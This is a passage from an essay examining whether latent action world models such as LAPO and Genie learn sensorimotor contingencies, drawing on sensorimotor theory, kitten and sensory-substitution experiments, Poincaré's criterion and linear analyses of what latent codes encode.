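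Outside games, researchers now often test codes with a linear probe, which predicts the true control as a weighted sum of the numbers in the code. This decoder also gets no input from the screen, and it is too simple to compute much itself. *One Prior, Two Dynamics* (2026) applies such probes to a model that learned its codes only from videos of people. On recordings of a humanoid robot, the probe accounted for about 28 per cent of the variation in the robot's movements, compared with 15 per cent for an earlier model. Codes learned from human movement therefore carry some information about a robot's movement, although this probe left most of the variation unexplained.

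The evidence that the codes recover real controls is good in simple games where the screen shows nearly everything. It is patchier where the view scrolls and still partial on robots.

### The argument from structure

The argument that a model might have sensorimotor knowledge comes from applying O'Regan and Noë's definition to these engineers' results. None of the engineers claims that a model has such knowledge.

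The definition equates a contingency with the structure of certain rules. Buhrmann and colleagues observe that most examples in the literature concern the sensory effects of arbitrary movements, and that these effects don't depend on what causes the movements. The square window's image narrows as the viewer walks round it, and would narrow by the same amount if somebody pushed the viewer along the same path in a wheelchair. O'Regan and Noë's account of shape also covers a viewer who stays still while somebody turns the window. A camera carried along the path would record the narrowing too, so a model trained on the video has access to an instance of the rule.

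O'Regan and Noë also give a reason to think that the arbitrary names of the codes don't matter. When an eye moves along a very long straight line, the line keeps stimulating the same receptors, and the pattern of activity in the brain stays the same. This would hold even if the optic nerve were scrambled, so the law doesn't depend on how the brain encodes the line. They add that nothing about a motor neuron by itself identifies to the brain which muscle it moves. On this view, a brain also starts with unnamed signals, which get their significance from the changes that go with them.

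Suppose a model's codes correspond to the controls and its forward model has learned how the image changes with each one. If a contingency is just this lawful relation between controls and image changes, the model has learned it, regardless of who was moving. The relevant contingencies for Genie are those of a game player, which link button presses to changes on the screen. For a model trained on head-camera video, they would be those of the person wearing the camera.

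Merging commands weakens this argument only to a limited extent. In the formula *s* = *g*(*m*), two commands with the same sensory result give the same *s*, so a code that doesn't distinguish them still predicts everything about the image that the formula determines. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* proves a practical counterpart. It concerns a policy in a deterministic world that chooses only codes already observed in its current situation, each leading to one definite outcome. If an ideal decoder turns each code into a command that produces that outcome, the policy earns exactly the same expected reward in the physical world as in the model.

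The best choice of codes may still differ from the best choice of commands. If two ways of reaching for a cup end in the same image but one takes more effort, both have the same code, so the policy can't select the easier one. A person would feel the difference in effort, but the structure in the video is at most the visual part of what a moving perceiver could learn.

### Answering "what if"

Sensorimotor knowledge covers movements the perceiver doesn't make, such as the steps a viewer standing still could take around the window. A video predictor without codes has nothing comparable, because it can only estimate what is likely to come next. A forward model can take the same frame with any code. With the sprite in the third cell, it predicts the second cell for A and the fourth for B, although only one of these happened in the video. Genie can likewise recreate a clip from the codes inferred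 from it, or start from the same picture and use different codes to produce events that nobody filmed.

In mathematical terms, Buhrmann and colleagues describe a contingency by the partial derivative ∂*s*/∂*m*, the change in sensation for a small change in the motor command with everything else held constant. For two discrete codes, the nearest equivalent is a difference:

forward(*o*, B) − forward(*o*, A)

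On the strip, the difference between the two predictions is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) − (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) = (0, −1, 0, 1, 0). Both predictions use the same earlier frame, so the difference is due entirely to the code. No single recording contains this comparison, because a recording shows only one thing happening after each moment.

This is probably the best reason to think the forward model has learned more than a summary of its videos. But *Reconstructing Is Not Acting* warns that a forward model can rely so heavily on the current frame that it largely bypasses the code. Its predictions would then be nearly the same for every "what if" question. Genie's demonstrations suggest that it doesn't have this fault, but low prediction error alone can't rule the fault out.

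Training also checks predictions only against what happens in the videos. If an expert never steps into a pit, the videos can't be used to check a prediction of what that step would do. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* took codes that a simulated robot could carry out in one situation and searched for commands that would carry them out in others. In 73 per cent of cases, the search found no command that came close enough. Given such a code, a forward model might predict a change that no available command could produce.

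*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) draws a stricter conclusion. It ranks systems on a five-step scale by how actions enter their predictions and puts models with inferred codes on the middle step. It holds that researchers must establish that such a model's codes identify the actions before they can test it on counterfactual questions. The model's answer to "what if B?" reflects knowledge about stepping right only if code B stands for stepping right. The "what if" argument therefore can't replace evidence that the codes match the controls.

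### Ownership and use

If the argument from structure succeeds, it establishes lawfulness but not the other two conditions. Noë writes that to be a perceiver is "to understand, implicitly, the effects of movement on sensory stimulation". A forward model with well-matched codes may nearly fit that description. But Noë also holds that experience gets its content from bodily skills, and that what people perceive depends on what they are ready to do. During training, a latent action model has no body and is not ready to do anything.

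The argument is strong because it ignores where movements come from, but for the same reason it can't show that any of them belong to the model. Buhrmann and colleagues similarly note that agents with the same kind of body and surroundings share a sensorimotor environment, but that this doesn't fully determine their habitats, the paths they actually produce. In a LAPO video, the expert produces those paths.

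The simplest systems also don't use the learned structure to guide behaviour. LAPO's policy plays without the forward model, and in Genie a person chooses each code. Garrido and colleagues trained a small controller to translate a robot's known commands into codes, which lets a planner use the forward model to compare possible movements. The planner does nearly as well as planners whose models learned from labelled data for the same kind of task. The learned structure guides behaviour in this case, but only because engineers connected the codes to the robot's commands.

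## The case that the codes only summarise observed change

Schmidt and Jiang conceded that when a button's effect is delayed, LAPO's policy models "the visible effects of an action, not the action itself". They explain the name "latent action" similarly, saying that each code captures the observable effects of what the agent did. A sceptic can go further and argue that a code need not reflect an agent's action at all, because the training procedure doesn't require that an action caused the difference between two frames.

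The survey *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video* (McCarthy and colleagues, 2024) raised this concern early. It noted that such codes "model all visual changes that occur in a video", when ideally they would represent only the changes that one agent's actions cause. The codes may also miss what a camera can't record, such as force, since a gentle grip on a cup and a hard one can look the same on video. Garrido and colleagues' model captured people entering a room as a latent action that it could transfer to other videos. If the camera's owner was sitting still, that code describes nothing the owner did.

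### Reading the code off the outcome

A player's command comes before its effect, but in training the code comes after it, because the inverse model computes the code from the same frame that the forward model will predict.

Suppose a journalist watches a football match and reports only that, in the second half, the home side scored once and the visitors didn't score. A reader who knows the half-time score can work out the final score, but the report didn't cause the goal. On the sceptic's view, the code is like the report and the forward model is like the reader.

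The difference between a motor command and a code inferred from observed change matters most when a command doesn't have its usual effect. If a person with paralysed eye muscles tries to look to the right, an inverse model given the images from before and after the attempt would output the same code as for an eye at rest. Because the code is computed from the outcome, it fits the outcome as closely as its capacity allows, so the model never trains on a code that specifies one change when another occurred.

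This objection isn't decisive, because people often identify causes from their effects. A detective can identify a shoe from a footprint if different shoes leave different prints. Similarly, a code inferred from the outcome could identify the action if the action left a distinctive trace and training kept that trace rather than others. Which traces training keeps is a mathematical question.

### What training keeps

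Zhang and colleagues answered it for their simplified model with two linear networks, where they could work out the result of training exactly. A frame is now a list of numbers, and the change between frames has two parts:

*o′* = *o* + *q* + *e*

The agent causes *q*, and anything else causes *e*. The agent's action *a* produces its part through a fixed matrix, *q* = *Xa*. The inverse and forward models are

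*z* = *Co* + *Do′*

*ô′* = *Ao* + *Bz*

where training adjusts the matrices *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*. Substituting the first line into the second, and subtracting the prediction from the true frame, gives the error:

*o′* − *ô′* = (*I* − *A* − *BC* − *BD*)*o* + (*I* − *BD*)(*q* + *e*)

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers as it is. Suppose that the change *q* + *e* is uncorrelated with the earlier frame. The average squared error is then the sum of the average squares of the two terms. *A* appears only in the first term, and nothing restricts it, so training can set *A* = *I* − *BC* − *BD* and make that term zero. This leaves

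average of ‖(*I* − *BD*)(*q* + *e*)‖²

*BD* compresses the change into as many numbers as the code has and then expands it again. Principal component analysis gives the *BD* with the least error. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. A code of eight numbers keeps the first eight directions, and the remaining error is the total variance in all the others.

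In this expression, *q* and *e* appear only as a sum. A change of a given size and direction counts the same whether a hand or a gust of wind caused it. The sceptic is therefore right about the linear model's objective, which rewards a compact description of change regardless of what caused it.

The code can also include part of the earlier frame, because *A* can subtract that part without affecting the prediction. *Action Transfer Across Character Body Plans in Latent-Action World Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in models of animated characters, where a code may store appearance, the scene's layout or the body of the character that moved. Zhang and colleagues analyse a remedy that other engineers had used, in which both of the inverse model's frames are altered in one way, for example by cropping them identically, and both of the forward model's frames in another. In the linear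 case, this removes the earlier frame from the code and leaves *z* = *D*(*q* + *e*), a cleaner summary of the change that still includes *e*.

### A code with room for one number

Suppose each frame consists of two numbers, the positions of a sprite and a cat, which move independently. The player controls the sprite. The sprite's moves have a variance of 1 and the cat's have a variance of 4, so the cat's moves are typically twice as large. The code is a single number.

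| What the code records | Remaining error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 |
| The sprite's move | 4 |
| An equal mixture of both | 2.5 |
| The cat's move | 1 |

Training therefore produces a code that records the cat's move exactly and contains no information about the player's action. The model scores well on the usual measure because the code accounts for 80 per cent of the change between frames. But anyone who played in this world by choosing codes, as people do in Genie, would control the cat instead of the player.

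If the variance of the cat's moves were 0.25 instead of 4, a code that recorded the sprite's movement would leave an error of 0.25, and one that recorded the cat's would leave an error of 1. The code would then match the player's action, although neither the player nor the model's design had changed. A code with two numbers would remove the error in both cases, but it would contain both movements without identifying which was the player's.

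Zhang and colleagues ran larger simulations, with frames of 128 numbers. The agent's actions had eight numbers, as did the actions of the other agents that produced *e*. After training, they measured how well linear predictors could use the code to recover the agent's changes, the other agents' changes and the earlier frame.

The agent's changes had a standard deviation of 1. When the other agents' changes had a standard deviation of 0.5, the code captured the agent's changes first, and a code of eight numbers worked best. When the other agents' changes had a standard deviation of 2, the code captured those first. No code size could then exclude them, because a short code captured only the other agents' changes and a longer one captured the agent's changes as well.

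Unstructured noise, such as random flicker that affects every number independently, did much less harm. It adds the same variance in every direction, so it doesn't change which directions vary most. At a standard deviation of 0.5, it made almost no difference to the code. Organised movement, such as a passer-by or a shaking camera, is a greater danger to the codes than a grainy picture.

When Zhang and colleagues provided the true action for only 1 per cent of the samples, and trained the code to predict it there, the model learned the agent's actions even under strong interference. These labels supplied the distinction between *q* and *e* that the original objective lacks.

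The exact ranking by variance may not hold for practical models, because they aren't linear and changes in real images don't simply add up. A deep network may also fit more into a short code than a linear one can. But practical models minimise the same kind of prediction error, so they still encode change without regard to its cause. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* finds information about exogenous change in the codes of a nonlinear robot model too.

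### Players who are easy to predict

The derivation assumed that the earlier frame gives no hint of what the agent will do. Most recordings break this assumption, since a competent player responds to what is on the screen. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the action into two parts:

*a* = *Πo* + *s*

The matrix *Π* represents the player's habits, the part of the action that follows from the frame. The remainder, *s*, is what the frame doesn't predict. The forward model receives the frame, so *A* can account for the effects of the habits as well. If *s* and *e* are uncorrelated with the frame, the error left for the code to reduce is

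average of ‖(*I* − *BD*)(*Xs* + *e*)‖²

Only the unpredictable part of the action remains in the formula. In the extreme case, a sprite always steps right on its strip. It acts at every step, but the forward model can predict every frame without a code, so there is nothing left for the code to record.

A player's habits can also change what the code records. Suppose the sprite's moves have a variance of 1 and the less active cat's have a variance of 0.25. If the player moves at random, a code of one number records the sprite. But if the sprite's position predicts 90 per cent of the variance in its moves, only 0.1 is left for the code to explain. This is less than the cat's 0.25, so the code records the cat, even though the player's moves are as large as before.

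In the simulations, the codes held less information about the action as the player became more deterministic. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on more random behaviour where possible and warn that recordings of experts may not be enough, which is a problem for a field that relies heavily on demonstrations by skilled people and programs. But the effect is a matter of degree, since LAPO learned from an expert's play and its codes still formed clusters that matched the buttons in several games.

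The result also weakens the argument that a forward model can be used to answer "what if" questions. A forward model that has picked up a player's habits mixes how the game works with how this player tends to behave, which Buhrmann and colleagues call the sensorimotor environment and the habitat. If the sprite in the videos always steps right, no code stands for a step left, and the model cannot predict one.

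Li, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Native Latent Action Models*, ran into a related problem with a much larger system. They took a video generator of about 4 billion parameters, already trained on footage of robots and people, and trained it further to serve as both inverse and forward model. In one test clip, a robot's left arm picks up a tissue. They computed one code from this clip and another from a version that repeats the first frame throughout. After 2,000 training steps, the forward model's video showed the arm moving towards a cup whichever code the model received.

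The generator could already produce a plausible continuation from the first frame, and early training suppressed the new pathway from the code instead of using it. This differs slightly from the linear analysis, where the forward model takes over only what can be predicted from the frame. Here, the generator relied on a typical movement that was wrong for the clip.

Li and colleagues solved the problem by training on pairs of clips that begin with the same frame but move differently. They made the second clip of each pair by freezing the original, pausing it, changing its speed or running it backwards. Since both clips start from the same frame, only the code can account for the difference. After 13,000 training steps on these pairs, the generated arm finished where it should for both codes. But pausing a video stops a passing cat as well as the robot's arm, so the pairs make the code represent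 movement without, by themselves, prioritising any particular agent's movement. The full system also used action labels for two of its 46 video sources.

### "Actions" in weather records

If the method summarises change of any kind, it should also work on data that contain no actions. *Self-Supervised Latent Action-Conditioned World Modeling for Time Series* (Kuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this. It adapts LAPO's design to time series, which are sequences of measurements such as hourly temperatures. The inverse model compares two stretches of data instead of two frames and picks two entries from a list of 16, which allows 256 codes. The paper uses "latent action" for whatever information explains the transition, and describes time series as passive observations that typically come without action signals.

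Five of the 21 datasets used to train the main version are for forecasting, where the second stretch follows the first in time. Four of these record electrical transformers, including the temperature of their oil, and the fifth records the weather. People's use of electricity affects a transformer, but nobody controls the oil temperature from one reading to the next, and the weather data contain no agent.

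The other 16 datasets are for classification, and many of them, such as Cricket, Handwriting and RacketSports, record people moving. But here the codes describe how series of the same class vary, not how one moment leads to the next. If two people write the same letter, for example, the code captures something about how the two recordings differ. So whether or not the data contain agents, the codes don't stand for actions that turned one series into the other.

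The codes are still informative. When Kuo and colleagues replaced them with random codes, average results worsened in all four groups of tasks. In several forecasting datasets, the codes for small changes formed a different pattern from the codes for large ones. In a few selected examples, one code appeared with series that were about to rise, whether they had been rising, falling or steady.

That last finding resembles some of the evidence for Genie, where one code moved characters in the same direction from four different starting pictures. A code can evidently keep its meaning across situations and help with prediction even when there is no action for it to match. Both are signs that training has found a regular kind of change, but to show that the change is an action, researchers need to compare the codes with commands that someone issued.

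Kuo and colleagues define what they mean by "action", so their use of the word isn't a mistake. But engineers use the same name for the codes of models trained on video, so the name isn't evidence of what a code contains. Under O'Regan and Noë's definition, a code for rising oil temperature can't represent a sensorimotor contingency, however regular the pattern, because no perceiver's movement produces the rise.

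### When a summary is also a recovery

Codes from video may still be actions in some cases. A method that finds upward trends in transformer data may still find buttons in a video game. The linear analysis shows how this can happen if *e* is zero, which leaves *q* = *Xa* as the only change. If the action consists of eight numbers with eight independent effects, the frames change in only eight directions, and a code of eight numbers captures every change without error. Anyone who knew the matrices could calculate the action from the code. In the example with the sprite, removing the cat leaves a code equal to the sprite's move multiplied by a constant.

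When the agent's choice is the only thing the earlier frame leaves undetermined, the code is both a compressed description of the difference between frames and a complete record of the action. The sceptic is then right that the code summarises observed change, but wrong that it does only that.

This reply depends on an action having the same effect in every frame, as it does in the linear model, where a sprite can't run into the end of its strip. The code must also have at least as many numbers as the action, or it keeps only the parts of the action with the largest effects. The analysis covers continuous codes, and discrete codes need their own conditions.

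Outside this ideal case, whether a summary recovers the action depends on how large the agent's effects are compared with other organised change, how much of the agent's behaviour the earlier frame predicts, and how much information the code can hold. The prediction error doesn't indicate whether these conditions are met, as the code that tracked the cat shows.

A better test varies the action and the rest of the scene separately. If the player repeats a move while the cat does something different, a code for the action should stay the same and a code for the cat should change. If the cat repeats its movement while the player does something different, the reverse should happen. A code that summarises all the observed change would change in both cases.

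McCarthy and colleagues make a similar distinction when they propose two standards for action codes. A code should make both the next frame and a robot's real action easier to predict. A code for the cat meets the first standard but not the second. The weather codes can meet the first, but the second doesn't apply because there is no action to predict.

LAPO's decoder and Genie's lookup table are tests of the second kind. Their success counts against the claim that the codes never contain the action, but not against the sceptic's account of how training works. In a game such as Maze, where almost nothing moves except the player's character, a good summary of the change will contain the player's move, so both sides should expect the codes to match the buttons. Their predictions should differ for a video of a busy kitchen, where the largest changes may come from the camera or from other people.

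## The case that contingencies need the perceiver's own movement

Both sides of that dispute judge a code by whether it matches what somebody did. A sensorimotor theorist can object that a match is not enough, because the model made none of the movements itself. Noë claims that learning requires moving, and many roboticists assume something close to this. According to *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development*, attempts to build robots that develop like infants all treat exploratory actions, and their effects on sensory input, as one of the main ways an agent learns. The best-known evidence that learning requires moving comes from experiments on kittens.

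### Kittens on a carousel

Richard Held and Alan Hein described the experiment in *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963). They used ten pairs of kittens. Eight of the pairs lived in the dark until they were 8 to 12 weeks old and then spent three hours a day in a lit drum with striped walls. One kitten of each pair walked round the drum in a harness attached to a pivoted bar, which carried the other kitten in a gondola along an equivalent path. Both kittens therefore saw much the same moving stripes, but only one produced the motion by walking.

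After about 30 hours in the drum, the active kittens blinked at approaching objects and stretched out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface. On a visual cliff, where a sheet of glass covers a shallow drop on one side and a deep one on the other, they stepped down on the shallow side in all 12 of their trials. The passive kittens lacked these responses and chose the two sides about equally often. They caught up within days once they could run about in the light.

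The passive kitten was in much the same position as a latent action model that learns from head-camera video, because what it saw changed lawfully with another animal's walking. But the kitten was less passive than the model, since it could move its eyes and experience the results. If it still failed to learn, a model that only receives video seems unlikely to succeed.

However, all the tests required the kittens to respond with a movement. A kitten that saw the drop but couldn't use what it saw to guide its paws would have scored the same as one that saw no drop. The results therefore support a claim about visually guided behaviour better than a claim about seeing. The passive kittens may have recovered quickly because they learned little in the gondola and then learned fast, or because they had already learned a lot about how scenes change and only needed to connect this to their own movements.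 In the second case they would resemble LAPO, which needs few labels once it has learned its codes. A comparison with kittens that went straight from darkness to free movement would help distinguish these explanations.

Another problem is that a kitten that steers has more reason to look where it is going. Richard Walk and colleagues argued in 1988 that attention might explain the difference. In their experiments, kittens that did not move themselves but had interesting moving objects to watch developed good depth perception, as tested on the visual cliff. If attention does explain the difference, self-movement helped Held and Hein's active kittens by keeping them attentive, and other things could have the same effect.

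A later study by Hein, Held and Gower (1970) is harder to explain by differences between animals. Each kitten had one eye open while it walked and the other eye open while an apparatus carried it. The kittens later guided their movements well with the first eye but not with the second. Each kitten had the same brain and legs whichever eye it used, so general weakness or drowsiness can't explain the result, although the kittens may have paid more attention while walking.

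Research on human infants suggests that some perception of motion doesn't depend on a long history of acting. Helmholtz's followers held that infants must learn to tell image motion caused by their own movement from image motion caused by moving objects. Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) argued against this because infants' ability to see a partly hidden object as a single thing when it moves is consistent with unlearned mechanisms. But an unlearned mechanism doesn't show that a perceiver could learn the difference just by watching, since the mechanism may have evolved in ancestors that moved themselves.

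Infants can also feel their own movements, and video doesn't contain that information. In *Detection of intermodal proprioceptive visual contingency*, Bahrick and Watson (1985) studied whether infants notice the match between what they feel as they move and a live video of their bodies. Five-month-olds distinguished the live display from one that didn't follow their movements, while three-month-olds showed no significant discrimination. This comparison requires both the image and the feeling of moving. A latent action model has only the image, so it can't distinguish a live display from an old recording.

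### Who controls the camera

Paul Bach-y-Rita's work with blind adults bears more directly on experience. In 1969 he and his colleagues described a chair with a square grid of 400 vibrating points in its back. A television camera controlled the points, so the sitter felt a coarse image of whatever was in front of the camera. After practice, sitters could recognise familiar objects.

Bach-y-Rita reported that people who aimed the camera themselves came to perceive objects in front of them, while those who felt images from a camera they didn't control described patterns of tickling on their backs. This is close to the contrast between a perceiver and a watcher, and has the advantage that participants could describe what they experienced. But much of the evidence consists of these descriptions, from people who knew what the device was for.

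In one episode, someone else zoomed the camera without warning a trained user, and the image suddenly grew. The user ducked backwards, away from the camera, even though the vibrations were on his back. He had not caused the change, but he responded as if something were approaching from the front. Users may therefore need to control the camera while learning to perceive with the device, but not every time they perceive with it afterwards.

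Later researchers studied distal attribution, the step from feeling a stimulus to perceiving a distant object as its cause. In *There Is Something Out There* (2005), Auvray, Hanneton, Lenay and O'Regan gave 60 people a head-mounted camera that turned images into sound, and told them nothing about how it worked. Participants generally worked out that their movements and the sounds were linked, but fewer concluded that the sounds came from objects in a space around them. So a perceiver who moves and notices the contingency may still need something more to form the idea of an external object.

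Buhrmann and colleagues discuss an experiment by Lenay and others that shows what movement can contribute with an even simpler device. A person wears a single light sensor on the hand, and a vibrator buzzes when the sensor points at a lamp. The sensor is either on or off, and no single reading contains information about the lamp's distance. The person can still judge the distance by sweeping the arm in an arc while keeping the sensor pointed at the lamp, because the way the elbow and shoulder angles vary together then depends on how far away the lamp is.

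A recording of the buzzing alone would not reveal the lamp's distance, because the sensor stays on at any distance while the person keeps the lamp in view. The information lies in the relation between this constant signal and the arm's changing position. The example shows that some contingencies can't be detected from the sensory record alone. It doesn't show that video is equally uninformative, since a camera image has far more detail than one light sensor and often contains cues to distance.

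### Poincaré's criterion

The mathematician Henri Poincaré proposed in the 1890s an account of what information movement itself could supply. He was asking how people arrive at the idea of space from sensations that are not themselves spatial. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019), in *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, restate his criterion that a change in the surroundings is a change of position if the perceiver can cancel its sensory effect by moving.

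If a vase moves a metre away, its image shrinks, but the viewer can get the original image back by stepping a metre towards it. The same step works for a lamp or a chair, so what the viewer learns about the step doesn't depend on the object. If someone paints the vase green, no step will restore the earlier image. The viewer can therefore sort changes into displacements and other changes without already having the idea of space.

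The criterion pairs a sensory change caused by the world with one caused by the perceiver's own movement, which undoes it. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt called the first exafference and the second reafference. For example, a vase's image shrinks as the vase moves away, then grows again as the perceiver walks towards it. A perceiver who couldn't tell the two causes apart couldn't distinguish this from the vase moving away and coming back, because the footage would be the same in both cases.

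### Counting the dimensions of space

In *Is there something out there?*, Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003) turned the criterion into a procedure that lets a simulated organism work out how many dimensions its space of movements has. The organism can send motor commands and receive sensory signals, but it starts with no knowledge of its own wiring or of what any command or signal stands for.

The Neurorobotics Project's *Inferring Space from Sensorimotor Dependencies*, a guide to a software version, gives the formula:

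*d* = *p* + *e* − *b*

Here *p* is the number of independent ways the sensory input can change when only the body moves, *e* is the number when only the environment changes, and *b* is the number when both change. Changes that the body and the environment can each produce are counted in both *p* and *e*, but only once in *b*. Subtracting *b* from *p* + *e* therefore leaves *d*, the number of independent changes that each can produce and that the body can cancel.

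Suppose a camera can slide along a rail and change its aperture, so *p* = 2. A lamp opposite it can slide along a parallel rail and change colour, so *e* = 2. When all of these vary, the image depends on the aperture, the colour and the lamp's position relative to the camera, so *b* = 3. The formula gives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, which is correct because the camera and lamp move along a single spatial dimension.

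In *Perception of the structure of the physical world*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues applied a more robust version of the algorithm to a simulated rat's head with two eyes, two ears and eight whiskers, in an environment of nine lights. They randomly mixed the 90 sensor readings into 300 signals and, separately, 300 motor outputs into 16 controls for the head and eyes. The algorithm had to start from these scrambled signals.

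The algorithm first varied its commands while the lights stayed still, and found 14 independent changes. There were 14 instead of 16 because the eyelids and pupil of each eye have the same effect, altering the amount of light. It then held its commands constant while the lights moved, and found 27 changes, three for each light. Together the two sets contained 35 independent changes, so *d* = 14 + 27 − 35 = 6. A rigid object in ordinary space can also move in six independent ways, along three directions and around three axes. The algorithm could then issue commands that moved the whole head rigidly, instead of producing the uncoordinated twitches it began with.

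The criterion can give the wrong answer. If the lamp on the rail changed in brightness instead of colour, the camera could cancel that change with its aperture. Then *b* would be 2 and the formula would give *d* = 2, although the rail has only one dimension. The Neurorobotics Project's guide mentions this kind of compensation, in which half-closing the eyes makes up for a brighter light. The problem didn't arise in the rat simulation because the lights moved but didn't change in brightness.

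The count doesn't use the values of the commands, since *p*, *e* and *b* all describe sensory input. The organism needs its commands only to separate the input it received while moving from the input it received while holding still. It also needs periods when nothing else moves, which the simulation provided. To produce a particular rigid movement, however, the algorithm needs the values, because it has to work out which command to send.

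A latent action model given a mixture of footage in which the camera moves, the lamp changes, or both can estimate *b*, but it has no record of which changes belong in *p* and which in *e*. A value of *b* = 3 could come from 2 + 2 − 1, as in the example, or from 2 + 1 − 0, a world in which moving the camera can't cancel any of the lamp's changes. The number of independent changes in the video therefore doesn't determine how many of them are displacements.

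Philipona and colleagues' algorithm is therefore like the engineers in O'Regan and Noë's submarine, who can send commands but have no information about what they do, whereas a latent action model doesn't have the commands. Outside information, such as a note of which clips came from a camera on a tripod, could replace part of what is missing. A model might also guess that the camera has moved when the whole scene shifts at once, but it would be relying on a regularity in the footage, while the organism knows when it sent a command.

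### Learning space by prediction

Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz brought the idea closer to modern machine learning with a network that predicts the next sensory state from the current one and the agent's motor states before and after the step. The network first compresses each motor state into a short list of numbers, *h*. The training objective has no spatial term, but the experimenters could check whether the values of *h* were arranged like the sensor's real positions.

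The researchers tested a simple grid world and a simulated three-segment arm that moved a small colour camera around a room. Each motor state set a posture, and several postures could put the camera in the same place. They compared three ways of exploring, with 50 runs of each.

When the environment moved at random during each step, the network predicted badly and, in the grid world, *h* had an arbitrary arrangement. When the environment always stayed still, neighbouring sensor positions had neighbouring values of *h*. When the environment stayed still during each step but moved between steps, *h* also reproduced the relative distances between positions. This last result fits Poincaré's criterion, since the agent could see the same view again from a different posture after the environment had shifted.

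In a footnote, Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz compare the first condition to the data that a passive agent usually receives in machine learning. The comparison only partly fits video, because most of a scene stays put from one frame to the next. In this respect, ordinary footage may be closer to the other two conditions. All three conditions included the agent's motor states, so the experiment compares ways of moving and doesn't compare moving with watching. It shows that having the commands isn't enough if the world changes too much while the agent acts. In the arm results, though, *h* captured some of the layout even in the first condition, because the walls of the room made certain views more common in certain postures.

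Other papers from this group are more explicit about what a watcher would lack. Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018), in *Learning agent's spatial configuration*, conclude that an agent can't use information about the outside world alone to deduce a notion of space that is independent of its environment, because that information depends mainly on what the environment contains. Terekhov and O'Regan (2019), in *Learning abstract perceptual notions*, call space an essentially sensorimotor notion that is "inaccessible for standard pattern-extracting techniques". They were referring to deep belief networks, an older kind of neural network, so applying their claim to latent action models is an inference. The difference could matter because a latent action model tries to reconstruct the missing motor information, while a deep belief network does without it.

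### A cancellation test for codes

Poincaré's criterion suggests a way to test that reconstruction. Film a scene from a fixed camera, shift everything in it a short distance to the right, and film it again. Call the two frames *o* and *o′*. A person behind the camera could restore the first view by stepping to the right. The corresponding question for a model is whether it has a code *z* for which

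forward(*o′*, *z*) ≈ *o*

A single success would prove little. The same code should cancel the same shift in any scene, just as the same step cancels the movement of a vase or a chair. The model should also have no code that cancels a change of colour.

Latent action models are likely to fail the last requirement. A model trained on street scenes may well have one code for a traffic light turning from red to green and another for it turning back, and each would cancel the other. Likewise, a code for a cat walking left would cancel a cat's walk to the right. Poincaré's criterion separates displacements from other changes only because a body can do a limited range of things. A person can step sideways but can't turn a green light red. Inferred codes have no such limit, since they can describe any change in the footage.

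To restore the limit, a researcher would have to allow only codes that some available command can carry out. In the full test, the researcher would shift the scene, find the code that cancels the shift, translate it into a command for a real camera, and check whether the original view returns. This test requires executed actions, as the sensorimotor theorist argues.

Published experiments ask a related but weaker question, which is whether codes cancel and combine with each other. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Additively Compositional Latent Actions for Embodied AI*, require that for any three frames *a*, *b* and *c* from the same scene,

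*z*(*a*, *c*) = *z*(*a*, *b*) + *z*(*b*, *c*)

This rule implies cancellation. If *a* and *b* are the same frame, it gives *z*(*a*, *c*) = *z*(*a*, *a*) + *z*(*a*, *c*), so the code for no change must be zero. If *c* is the same frame as *a*, the rule gives 0 = *z*(*a*, *b*) + *z*(*b*, *a*), so the code for a reversed change is the original code with its sign flipped.

The rule also discourages codes that copy the later frame. Suppose a code recorded only the cell where the sprite ended up on its strip. The codes for moving from the second cell to the third and from the third to the fourth would be 3 and 4, which add up to 7, but the code for the whole move would be 4. Codes that record the distance moved would be 1, 1 and 2, which do add up.

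Adding codes has a limitation, because a sum is the same in any order, but the result of a series of actions sometimes depends on their order. If the sprite is at the left-hand end of the strip, pressing left and then right takes it to the second cell, since the first press does nothing. Pressing right and then left returns it to the end. Additive codes can describe both journeys only if the press against the wall has a code of zero. *Sensory Commutativity of Action Sequences for Embodied Agents* (2020), which also builds on Poincaré, investigates when the order of actions affects what an agent senses. The result of large rotations also depends on their order, and Wei and colleagues left out robot clips that contained such rotations.

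*ALAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained codes to satisfy two requirements, composition and reversal. The errors on videos held back from training were 25 to 85 times smaller than those of a model without these requirements. Adding the codes to an existing robot controller raised its average success rate on 50 simulated tasks from 47.9 to 85.0 per cent, while a comparable version without the requirements reached 70.7 per cent. The structure evidently helped this controller, which also learned from labelled robot actions.

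*See Once, Then Act* (2025) uses another consistency check. The system samples a code, generates future frames from it, and trains the inverse model to recover the same code from those frames. This makes the two networks consistent about what a code does, but a code for a cat's movement could pass the check as well as one for the perceiver's own movement.

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) challenge all such checks most directly in *Algebraic Consistency Alone Does Not Certify Temporal Structure in Latent Action Models*. They point out that any difference between states composes and reverses perfectly. If a cat's positions in three frames are 1, 5 and 2, the changes are +4 and −3, which add up to the overall change of +1. This holds even if the frames came from different days. A model that learns to add the right difference to the earlier frame's features will therefore pass both checks to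 the extent that it predicts well.

They showed this in a simulated world with one quantity that the agent controlled and another that it didn't. Codes for either quantity had essentially zero error on both checks. But the code for the controlled quantity predicted the agent's actions perfectly, while the code for the other contained no information about them.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on real recordings after replacing each later frame with a different one from the same recording. In kitchen videos, this raised the composition error of a model trained to compose its codes only from 0.015 to 0.020, still far below the 0.084 of a model trained on the correct frames without that requirement. Their proof covers models that add the decoded code to the earlier features, but models of two other designs behaved similarly. On simulated robot data, requiring codes to compose even lowered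 the share of the variance in the robot's actions that a linear probe could recover from the code, from 49 to 41 per cent.

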